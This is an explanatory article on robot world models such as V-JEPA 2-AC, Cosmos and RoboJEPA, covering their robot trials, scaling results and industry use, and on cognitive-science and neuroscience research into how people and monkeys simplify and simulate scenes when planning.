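Ten trials are too few to measure a small difference reliably. A robot that succeeds half the time will succeed in eight or more of ten trials about once in every 18 sets. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the box in 80% of trials in one laboratory and 50% in the other, a gap that could easily be chance. On pick-and-place, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 29 of 40 trials and Octo in 5, a difference too large to be easily explained by chance. But Octo is an old policy, so the result is weaker evidence of how V-JEPA 2-AC compares with newer ones.

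V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the box in only 5 of 20 trials but picked it up and placed it in 13 of 20, even though placing a box normally requires grasping it first. The two tests must have differed in difficulty or scoring, so the scores don't cleanly measure how well the system grasps. They may also underestimate what the design can do, because Terver and colleagues later found an error in the code for the rollout loss.

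### The same search with a video generator

Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator. They took a version with 7 billion weights, trained on 20 million hours of video, and trained it further on Droid to accept robot actions. In the second laboratory, with ten trials per task, Cosmos reached the target position 80% of the time and grasped the box 20% of the time. It never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place. V-JEPA 2-AC also grasped the box 20% of the time there, but it grasped the cup in 60% of trials and completed the pick-and-place in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

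Choosing one action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and four minutes with Cosmos, both on a single graphics card. The Cosmos planner also tried only 80 candidate actions in each of its ten rounds, against 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC. Each prediction therefore took about 0.3 seconds with Cosmos, 150 times as long as the 0.002 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. A pick-and-place of 18 actions needs about five minutes of computing with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos.

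Cosmos may have failed partly because its search considered so few candidates. Using 800 candidates per round would have taken 40 minutes per action, too slow for a practical test on a robot. Assran and colleagues believed theirs was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. Nvidia has since released Cosmos 3, which can also generate robot actions such as joint angles and gripper positions, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026).

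The planner scored both systems' plans in a latent space, using Cosmos's own encoder for the goal image when it tested Cosmos, so the trials did not simply compare pixels with representations. The systems also differed in how their latent spaces were trained (Cosmos's by reconstruction) and in how they predicted, since Cosmos removes noise over many steps while V-JEPA 2-AC predicts in one pass. V-JEPA 2-AC was much more practical for this kind of search, but the trials do not show which of these differences mattered most.

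### Intermediate goals, camera position and short tasks

For pick-and-place, V-JEPA 2-AC needed three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner worked towards them in that order, for four, ten and four steps.

The intermediate images address the same problem that the door posed in the wall example. Suppose the only goal image shows a cup on the far side of the table with the gripper beside it. A planner that looks one action ahead, as this one did in the timing comparison, can reduce the distance immediately by moving the empty gripper across the table. Going to the cup first helps only later. The person who took the three pictures had already worked out the order of the task, so the robot only had to plan short movements between known stages. Looking further ahead would remove the need for these images, but Assran and colleagues expect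 longer plans to bring the same growing errors and larger searches as in simulators.

The camera's position also mattered. Commands to the arm, such as a move of 5 cm to the left, use directions fixed to its base. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer those directions from the camera image, but the base is often out of view, so the image doesn't determine them. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked well, so the success rates come from a favourable setup. Goal images are also awkward outside a laboratory, because somebody has to arrange the finished scene and photograph it. Assran and colleagues suggest goals in words as a more natural alternative.

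### RoboJEPA and the effect of scale

V-JEPA 2-AC came in one size and used one kind of arm, so its trials couldn't show whether more data or a larger predictor would help. To find out, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion weights. All use the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. The training data combine 23 public collections from 12 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and humanoids. They contain 15,022 hours of video, or 6,692 hours of robot activity when scenes filmed by several cameras count once. That is more than 100 times the activity V-JEPA 2-AC learned from.

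RoboJEPA's representation, like V-JEPA 2's, contains more numbers than the image it encodes. At the lower of the two training resolutions, it has about 499,000 numbers per camera image. RoboJEPA therefore tests prediction in a learned space, but not the kind of compression that CompACT or LeWorldModel attempts.

Zholus and colleagues measured each model's average error over nine-step rollouts in scenes it had not seen. They then looked for a scaling law, a formula that relates error to the amount of computation spent on training. With $C$ for the number of arithmetic operations, the best fit was:

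$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

Here $E$ is an error floor that more computation cannot reduce, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. In an ordinary power law, $\gamma$ is zero and every tenfold increase in computation divides the error above the floor by the same factor, but in this fit the factor grows. For real Droid recordings it is about 2.4 between $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ operations and about 3 between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$. However, little error is left above the floor of 0.218 at that scale. The formula gives a total error of roughly 0.23 at $10^{22}$ operations and 0.22 at $10^{23}$, so ten times the computation reduces the error by about 5%. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the models are close to the limit of their current data and training method.

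Zholus and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion weights and used it to predict the errors of the two largest. On Droid its predictions were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.0020 for the ordinary power law. That accuracy is impressive, but it isn't an independent test, because they chose this formula from four for predicting those two models best. Predicting the error of a 20-billion-weight model would be an independent test.

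### From lower error to better plans

In simulated kitchens, Zholus and colleagues found that lower prediction error led to better plans, and that skills appeared in a consistent order as training computation grew. Models could move the gripper to a target from about $10^{20}$ operations, and could do so without dropping a held object from about $3 \times 10^{20}$. Reaching around an appliance started to work near $10^{21}$. No model could push an object towards a target until about $10^{22}$, even though any movement in the right direction counted as success.

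At first, better prediction did not reliably lead to better planning on the appliance task. Larger models did not consistently do better, and one with 300 million weights beat one with a billion. The models had trained on rollouts of only two steps, but going around an obstacle requires accurate prediction over more steps. Zholus and colleagues therefore repeated the final stage of training with ten-step rollouts and some higher-resolution images. Success then rose steadily with computation. Models with fewer than 300 million weights still left the gripper stuck on the wrong side of the appliance, while larger ones got it around.

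The longer training also lowered the floor $E$, so the floor depends partly on the training recipe and is not a fixed limit on predicting robot video. The rollout length and the resolution changed together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Terver and colleagues had found that longer training rollouts hurt planning in simulators but helped on Droid. That may be why RoboJEPA, which was trained mostly on data from real robots, benefited.

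### RoboJEPA on a real arm

In the real trials, Zholus and colleagues used a Franka arm with one camera beside it and one on its wrist. The planner received only a picture of the finished task, without intermediate goals. It looked five steps ahead, scored 4,096 candidate plans in each round of search, and made two moves before planning again. The first plan of an episode took 15 rounds, or about 300,000 single-step predictions. Even with the largest model, this took only several seconds because the robot was connected to a cluster of graphics processors. A home robot would need a similar connection or a search that takes much less computation.

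The table gives the success rate for each predictor size. Lifting counted as a success if the object was in the air at the end of the episode. Pick-and-place counted as a success if the object ended up at the target, no matter how often the arm dropped it on the way. The last two rows show results for policies from the company Physical Intelligence that follow written instructions.

| System | Grasp (%) | Lift and hold (%) | Pick and place (%) |
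|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million weights | 30 | 2 | 17 |
| 50 million | 30 | 8 | 13 |
| 100 million | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 300 million | 37 | 18 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| 2 billion | 43 | 40 | 31 |
| 4 billion | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| 8 billion | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π0-FAST | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 | 5 | 0 | 53 |

Size clearly helped with grasping and lifting, where its rank correlation with success is 0.90 and 0.95 respectively. For pick-and-place the correlation is about 0.6, and the 2-billion-weight model did best. Zholus and colleagues report 30 episodes per model and task, though lifting scores such as 2% and 18% fit 50 episodes better. With 30 episodes, the pick-and-place gap between the smallest model (17%) and the largest (27%) is three successes, which could be luck.

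Much of the improvement came from better control of the gripper. Models with at least 2 billion weights kept it closed after grasping, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. Partial scores for lifting are consistent with this. The 100-million-weight model got 72% of the way through the task on average but finished it in 20% of episodes, while the largest got 65% of the way and finished in 50%. Smaller models moved smoothly and approached objects accurately, but they couldn't recover from a bad grasping position, as larger ones often could.

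A planner can open its gripper by mistake if the predicted representation changes too little when an object falls. For example, a small error in predicting the background could make a plan that drops a cup score slightly better. If the model also predicts the fall, the plan scores much worse because the cup is no longer in the gripper, and the search rejects it. This is a plausible explanation for why larger models do better, since the small models' decoded predictions blurred contact between gripper and object, but Zholus and colleagues didn't test it.

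The comparison with the two policies is loose, as Zholus and colleagues acknowledge. Both policies had extra training on Droid, but they received instructions in words, while RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal. π0.5 was the best system at pick-and-place, succeeding twice as often as the largest RoboJEPA, but it never completed a lift. This may be because Droid consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks and rarely uses the word "lift". A planner that works towards a picture doesn't depend on vocabulary, which is an advantage for unusual requests.

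RoboJEPA scored 27% on pick-and-place, compared with 65% to 80% for the older V-JEPA 2-AC, but the objects, cameras and scoring differed, so the figures don't show that the older system was better. V-JEPA 2-AC was also given the two intermediate pictures, while RoboJEPA had to find the stages of the task itself.

Zholus and colleagues say that prediction error is a reliable substitute for tests on real robots, but their evidence is strongest for simple movements in simulation. They ran more than 50,000 episodes, but fewer than 1,000 of RoboJEPA's episodes were on the real arm, and on the hardest real task the models with the most training were not consistently better. Prediction error could still save a great deal of work by ruling out weak models before anyone tests them on a real robot.

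### The encoder that did not scale

RoboJEPA first used the V-JEPA 2 encoder. Although the encoder was frozen, the predictor often collapsed beyond a certain size, and adding data made training unstable or caused it to diverge. Switching to V-JEPA 2.1 solved these problems. Freezing the encoder keeps the targets from collapsing, but a predictor can still converge to nearly constant outputs when it fails to learn how the targets vary.

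Zholus and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA 2.1 was a better basis than V-JEPA 2 for predicting robot movements because it captures more local detail. In published tests the two encoders are nearly equal at recognising actions, but V-JEPA 2.1 has about twice V-JEPA 2's score on segmentation and less than half its error in estimating depth. V-JEPA 2.1 does worse on IntPhys 2, the benchmark of impossible events, with 58.8% against 66.0%. Its advantage in predicting robot movements therefore apparently came from better spatial detail, since its intuitive physics score was lower. The comparison isn't controlled, because the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder was also twice as large and was trained differently.

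If Zholus and colleagues are right, the argument for discarding detail is more complicated. An encoder can drop details such as leaves, but the representation that worked on a robot was the one that kept more information about each small patch of the picture. Their explanation also fits Terver and colleagues' planning tests, in which DINO encoders did better than the first two V-JEPA encoders.

### What companies deploy and release

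Companies mostly use world models to generate video. The clearest example in a running service is Waymo, which operates driverless taxis and has adapted Genie 3, Google DeepMind's interactive scene generator, into a simulator for its driving software (Waymo, 2026). The simulator, called the Waymo World Model, generates camera images and matching lidar data, which are distances measured with lasers. Engineers can change the car's route, the positions of other road users, or the weather, and can describe some changes in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

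Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant, which its cars could not safely encounter often enough to learn from. The generator learned about such things from Genie 3's large and varied training video, not from Waymo's own driving.

Waymo also uses the model to replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for instance to test whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first. The recording shows only how the other driver reacted to a car that waited, so the model has to generate the reaction to a car that didn't, and the result depends on how realistic that reaction is. Waymo's announcement includes no measurement of how often such reactions match those of real drivers, so it establishes that the company uses the simulator and what it can render, but not how reliable its results are.

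World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) also generates images and video, along with explicit 3D scenes. It handles text, images, video and 3D data together and attaches every input picture to a position in space. Users choose a camera path, and Atlas generates up to a minute of video along it. World Labs says one use is reconstructing real places for robot simulators. One risk is that Atlas invents parts of a scene the photos don't show, and an invented wall in a simulator may teach a robot to avoid something that isn't there. In the company's garden example, Atlas reproduced the garden from one photo but invented the buildings around it. With photos of the cottage and the main house added, it reproduced the whole scene.

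Atlas predicts the result of one kind of action, moving a camera. A robot pushing a cup needs to predict how the cup will move, which is a different problem from showing the cup from another side. World Labs says one purpose of world models is to help plan robot actions, but Atlas's demonstrations show generation and reconstruction.

World-action models come closer to controlling robots. Runway, best known for video generation, released Praxis-1 in September 2026. The model learned from large-scale video and outputs actions based on camera images, the robot's state and a task. Runway's product page gives no success rates and doesn't specify whether Praxis-1 generates future video as it acts. That choice made little difference for Fast-WAM on familiar tasks but a large one on new tasks. Without this information, Praxis-1 can't count as evidence for or against predicting before acting. By contrast,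 the robotics company 1X explains in *From Video to Action* (2026) that the actions of its humanoid, NEO, come from video that the model generates.

Runway also sells a video generator for robotics. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* describes how the company tested eight robot policies in generated video. As an external check on the generator, it compared the results with those of the same policies on real arms in RoboArena, a public benchmark. Google's robotics team used Veo in the same way.

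None of these companies says its system plans by comparing compressed predictions, as V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA do. JEPAs are also uncommon in research papers. Of the 163 systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 63 were diffusion models, 37 generated their output piece by piece, and only 5 were of the JEPA type. The survey left out encoders that don't accept actions, so it undercounts work on JEPAs in general. It also left out industrial models released without a paper, such as Genie 3. The imbalance partly reflects demand for simulators and video tools, which have to produce images, so it doesn't show which kind of model plans better.

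A company's clip of a robot folding a shirt shows only that the robot folded that shirt once. Measuring a success rate requires fixing the tasks beforehand and counting the failures, and comparing models requires running them on the same tasks. Ten trials of V-JEPA 2-AC against Octo meet that standard, though so few trials give imprecise results. Shared leaderboards provide better evidence. OpenWAM, a world-action model trained on about 6,400 hours of first-person human video and robot recordings, ranks first on a leaderboard for real two-armed robots, with twice the success rate of π0.5.

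Open releases let other laboratories run their own trials. Runway has published Praxis-1's weights under a licence that allows commercial use, and Meta's team has released every RoboJEPA model with the code for running it on a robot. Anyone with a Franka arm could test both with the same objects on the same table, though Praxis-1 might need some training on that arm first. Atlas is available only to people who request early access, and the Waymo World Model is an internal tool, so outsiders can't test it this way.

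## How people and animals simplify before they act

Advocates of compression often appeal to human thinking. Craik proposed that a mental model need only match the world in the aspects that matter at the moment, and LeCun points to how infants come to understand objects. Psychologists have since found that people leave out much of a scene when they plan, but decide what to leave out separately for each task, which most trained encoders can't do.

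### Obstacles in a maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked people to steer a blue dot through on-screen mazes to a goal. Every maze had the same plus-shaped wall in the middle and seven obstacles, which were arranged differently each time. People could see the whole maze, so they could take every obstacle into account.

The researchers' model picks a subset $c$ of the obstacles, plans the best route as if the others didn't exist, and then scores that route in the real maze:

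$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

VOR stands for "value of representation", $\pi_c$ is the plan, $U$ is minus the number of steps the plan takes in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in the subset. Suppose obstacle A blocks the shortest route, which would take 12 steps. A clear route takes 14 steps, and obstacle B sits in a far corner. A plan that ignores A runs into it and gets stuck, so it scores very low. Considering only A gives −14 − 1 = −15, and considering both gives −16, so the best representation contains only A.

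In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally gave higher ratings to obstacles that the model included. Because these ratings depend on people's impressions of their own thinking, Ho and colleagues also tested memory by showing two possible positions and asking which had held an obstacle. Some of these mazes had obstacles that affected the choice of route but were far from the best route, so closeness alone couldn't explain the results. In another version, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse while planning. The model helped predict behaviour on every measure, even after the researchers accounted for ten other explanations.

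They also showed the same mazes to people who didn't have to plan. Some did an unrelated task, and others followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a route an earlier participant had taken. What these people remembered could not fully explain the planners' answers, so some of the selection must come from planning itself.

But the model has to plan with each of the 128 subsets of the seven obstacles to find out which to ignore, and that is far more work than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues present the model as a standard for what an ideal planner would choose, and leave open how people decide which obstacles to ignore.

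### Adding objects as they come up

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a method that needs less computation. Their model starts with only the dot, the goal and the central wall. It plans a route, simulates following it, and checks the real picture one step ahead. If an obstacle is in the way, the model adds it to memory and plans again from there. It may drop obstacles from memory if it hasn't encountered them for a while.

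Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data from Ho's experiments. On the memory test they highlight, the two models' predictions matched people's answers almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The new model was clearly better at predicting which obstacles people would uncover with the mouse (0.88 against 0.65 on one set of mazes, and 0.95 against 0.74 on another).

In a second task, people saw a ball above an array of bumpers and guessed which of five bins it would land in. Some bumpers were in the ball's path but made no difference to the bin. Others made a large difference, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Ho's model predicts that people will remember the second kind and forget the first, but people remembered the first kind better. Across all the bumpers, the new model's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with people's memory, compared with −0.65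 for Ho's.

So people seem to use a rougher test of relevance than whether an object would change their decision. They represent an object when the motion they imagine runs into it. This test sometimes keeps useless details, but a person can apply it during a single simulation. Both tasks were simple, though, with a still picture, one moving object and everything in view. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most real scenes are more complex.

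### Approximate and partial simulation

The simulator in the ball task follows a 2013 proposal by Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum that people judge physical scenes by running rough simulations, much as a video game's physics engine does. They showed people towers of blocks and asked whether each would fall. To represent uncertainty about the blocks' exact positions, their model starts each run from a slightly different arrangement and counts the outcomes. If the tower falls in seven runs out of ten, the model gives a 70% chance that it will fall. The model also reproduced a typical human mistake, expecting a precarious but stable tower to fall.

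This is good evidence that people's judgments resemble noisy prediction. It has little bearing on how to learn a representation from video, because the researchers gave the model the blocks and the laws of physics.

*Limits on the use of simulation in physical reasoning* (2019) reports three kinds of error that a full simulation should not produce. People often lost track of which object was which, and they put events in the wrong order. They also committed the conjunction fallacy, rating two events happening together as more likely than one of the two. A simulation can't do this, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues argue in *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* that problems like these threaten the whole theory that people reason about physics by simulation.

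Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, reply that people simulate only part of the scene. In their videos, a cannonball flies towards a pink sphere that is falling towards a hole in some grass. If the question is whether the sphere will land on the grass, without any mention of the cannonball, some people may not bother to move the cannonball in their heads. Writing $H$ for a hit, $G$ for landing on the grass and $p(S)$ for the chance that a person simulates the cannonball:

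$$p(G) = p(S)\big[p(H)\,p(G \mid H) + (1-p(H))\,p(G \mid \neg H)\big] + (1-p(S))\,p(G \mid \neg H)$$

Suppose the sphere is directly above the hole, so it reaches the grass only if the cannonball hits it. If the cannonball has a 90% chance of hitting the sphere, and a hit knocks the sphere onto the grass 90% of the time, the chance that both happen is 81%. The chance that the sphere lands on the grass is also 81%, but anyone who leaves out the cannonball will put it at zero. If people include the cannonball 87% of the time, their average answer is about 70%, lower than for the two events together.

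The figure of 87% gave the best fit to the answers of 60 people. Over all 15 scenes, people correctly rated the combination lower, by about 6 points. In the scenes most like those of the earlier study, they rated it about 9 points higher. The model's predictions of these differences had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, but this is weaker evidence for the model because it used people's own ratings of the separate probabilities as inputs. People also made the error in a few scenes where the model predicted little or none, so partial simulation probably isn't the only cause.

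Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman later found a much stricter limit, reported in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025). They showed people animations in which bouncing balls vanished, and asked them to imagine the rest of the motion. Across nine experiments with 313 people, participants were accurate with one ball, but with two, their answers fitted a model that moves one ball at a time. Making the balls move together helped only a little. According to Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), offering more money didn't help, but people did much better when the balls stayed visible.

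People who can imagine only one moving ball at a time presumably can't choose a movement by comparing thousands of plans, as RoboJEPA's planner does. They must rely more on good first guesses, like those of LeWAM's policy. But the experiments tested deliberate imagination, and the brain may predict other things, such as the effects of its own movements, without this limit.

### A new selection for every task

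In Ho's mazes, an obstacle that a person ignored was still on the screen. The person saw the maze before selecting which obstacles to consider, so they could look again if the plan failed. With a frozen encoder, encoding another frame doesn't help, because the encoder drops the same objects every time.

A person lifting a cup could ignore a box on the same table, but V-JEPA 2-AC uses the goal image only to score predicted outcomes. Its encoder represents the table the same way whether the task is to lift the cup or close the box, and its predictor forecasts everything in that representation.

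An encoder that worked for all of Ho's mazes would need to keep all seven obstacles, since any of them might block the route in the next maze. The human results therefore support a planner that selects a few things from a detailed representation, rather than an encoder that discards most details in advance. This is a more limited argument for compression than LeCun's, though it fits the "configurator" in his 2022 proposal. Slots might make such a planner easier to build, because it could skip the slots it doesn't need.

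People lose some information whatever the task. The eye can't see most ultraviolet light, for example. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) adds that people can also lose information later, either by never attending to a feature or by taking it in and letting it fade because the task doesn't require it. People who use a simple representation in an easy task may still be capable of a richer one, so the paper's experiments made success depend more and more on knowing the whole mix of colours in a display.

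Choosing which details to consider for each task can also go wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends Ho's model to a driving simulator and infers from people's behaviour which details they tend to leave out. One of its examples is a driver who tends to ignore ice. A planner that selects its own details would need some protection against leaving out ones that matter.

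### Predicting the activity of monkey neurons

Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison with the models in the earlier sections. In *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation* (2023), Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues compared many kinds of predictive network with recordings from monkeys playing a simple video game. The monkey has to move a paddle to intercept a ball that passes behind a screen-coloured block. The recordings cover 1,889 units (single neurons or small groups) in the dorsomedial frontal cortex.

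None of the networks had trained on the game. Each received the frames in which the ball was visible and then ran forward by itself while the ball was hidden. The researchers measured how well each network's internal activity predicted the neurons' activity, where 100% would be a perfect correlation.

| What predicted the neurons | Match (%) |
|---|---|
| Networks trained to predict pixels | 14–25 |
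| Networks with object slots | 14–23 |
| Predictors on encoders trained on still images | At most 30 |
| Two video-trained encoders (VC-1 and R3M), no predictor | 19–25 |
| The same two encoders with a predictor | 46–49 |
| The ball's true position | 51 |
| The ball's true position and velocity | 61 |

Adding a predictor to VC-1 or R3M roughly doubled the match to neural activity, so the neurons' activity while the ball was hidden didn't just reflect the last image. Predicting in a latent space also clearly beat predicting pixels, which is the result people usually quote.

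The human data gave the opposite result. People and networks watched simulated scenes and judged whether two objects would touch. People were right 74% of the time. The pixel predictors came closest to that accuracy, at 61% to 63%, and also best matched the pattern of people's answers. Adding a predictor to a frozen encoder made little difference. Across all the networks, accuracy on this task was unrelated to how well a network tracked the ball in the monkeys' game. Nayebi and colleagues conclude that VC-1 with a predictor matches both sets of data "reasonably", which is fair, but that network isn't the best match to both.

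VC-1 also fits LeCun's argument poorly, because its encoder learned by reconstructing hidden patches of single video frames. The study therefore supports predicting in latent space, but doesn't show that an encoder should learn without reconstructing pixels. The comparison with pixel predictors is uneven too, because they trained only on simulated scenes, while VC-1 had learned from more than 5.6 million frames of first-person video.

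### Brain scans and newer video models

Work in 2026 has moved to much larger models and to brain scans of people watching videos. Bang, Chung and Kim (2026), in *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, used scans of ten people watching three-second clips. They had a video generator produce the next second of each clip and used its internal features to predict the brain responses. These features explained about 33% of the variation that any model could explain. The model's representation of the clip itself explained about 11%, and the first set of features also explained nearly all of that.

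That comparison exaggerates the benefit of prediction, because the features for the clip came from the generator's input, before any of its 40 layers had processed it, while the best features for the future came from a layer well inside the network. A fairer test used a related model that reconstructs a noisy version of the clip, and its features explained 30%. Prediction and reconstruction did equally well in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, and prediction did better in later areas.

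The best match came from the first denoising step, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a robot's action network needed only that step.

V-JEPA 2 has become a common tool in this field. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a system that uses features from two of its layers to predict activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex. *NEvo* (2026) uses V-JEPA 2 to design videos that should strongly activate a chosen brain region. Both systems use brain scans to learn how the encoder's features map to brain activity, and neither uses V-JEPA 2's predictor. Their success is therefore evidence that the encoder's features are rich, but not that V-JEPA 2 predicts the way the brain does.

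### What a match with the brain can show

Comparing neural networks with brain activity can rule out some explanations of how animals predict motion. According to Nayebi and colleagues, an earlier study found that networks trained to track a hidden ball from moment to moment matched monkeys' neurons better than networks trained only to predict where it would end up. This is evidence that the monkeys' brains do something like a rollout, simulating the motion step by step. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* treats whether brains do this as the central question in the debate, since people could also answer many physical questions with a learned shortcut.

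A match between a network and the monkeys' neurons is much weaker evidence about how the brain, or a machine, should learn. The ball's true position and velocity, just four numbers, predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the networks did. A network can therefore score well by keeping track of the ball, however it learned to do so. *Life and Understanding* raises a similar objection to Battaglia's physics engine, questioning what its human-like answers could tell us about mechanisms in the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), whose comparison includes V-JEPA 2, argues that the pattern of matches across brain regions reveals the limits of current models.

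People may simplify so heavily because they can imagine so little at once. Computers have different limits, so they needn't simplify in the same way. Chen and colleagues tested how such limits affect planning by penalising simulated planners for each object they kept in memory and for each step of their search. Under most combinations of penalties, the best planner added objects as they came up. But when the memory penalty was low and the search penalty was high, the best planner kept every object from the start. A robot's computer has plenty of memory, which might favour keeping everything, but extra tokens also slow down every prediction. How much a robot should leave out depends on how much memory and computing time the extra objects take up, which engineers have to measure on the robot.
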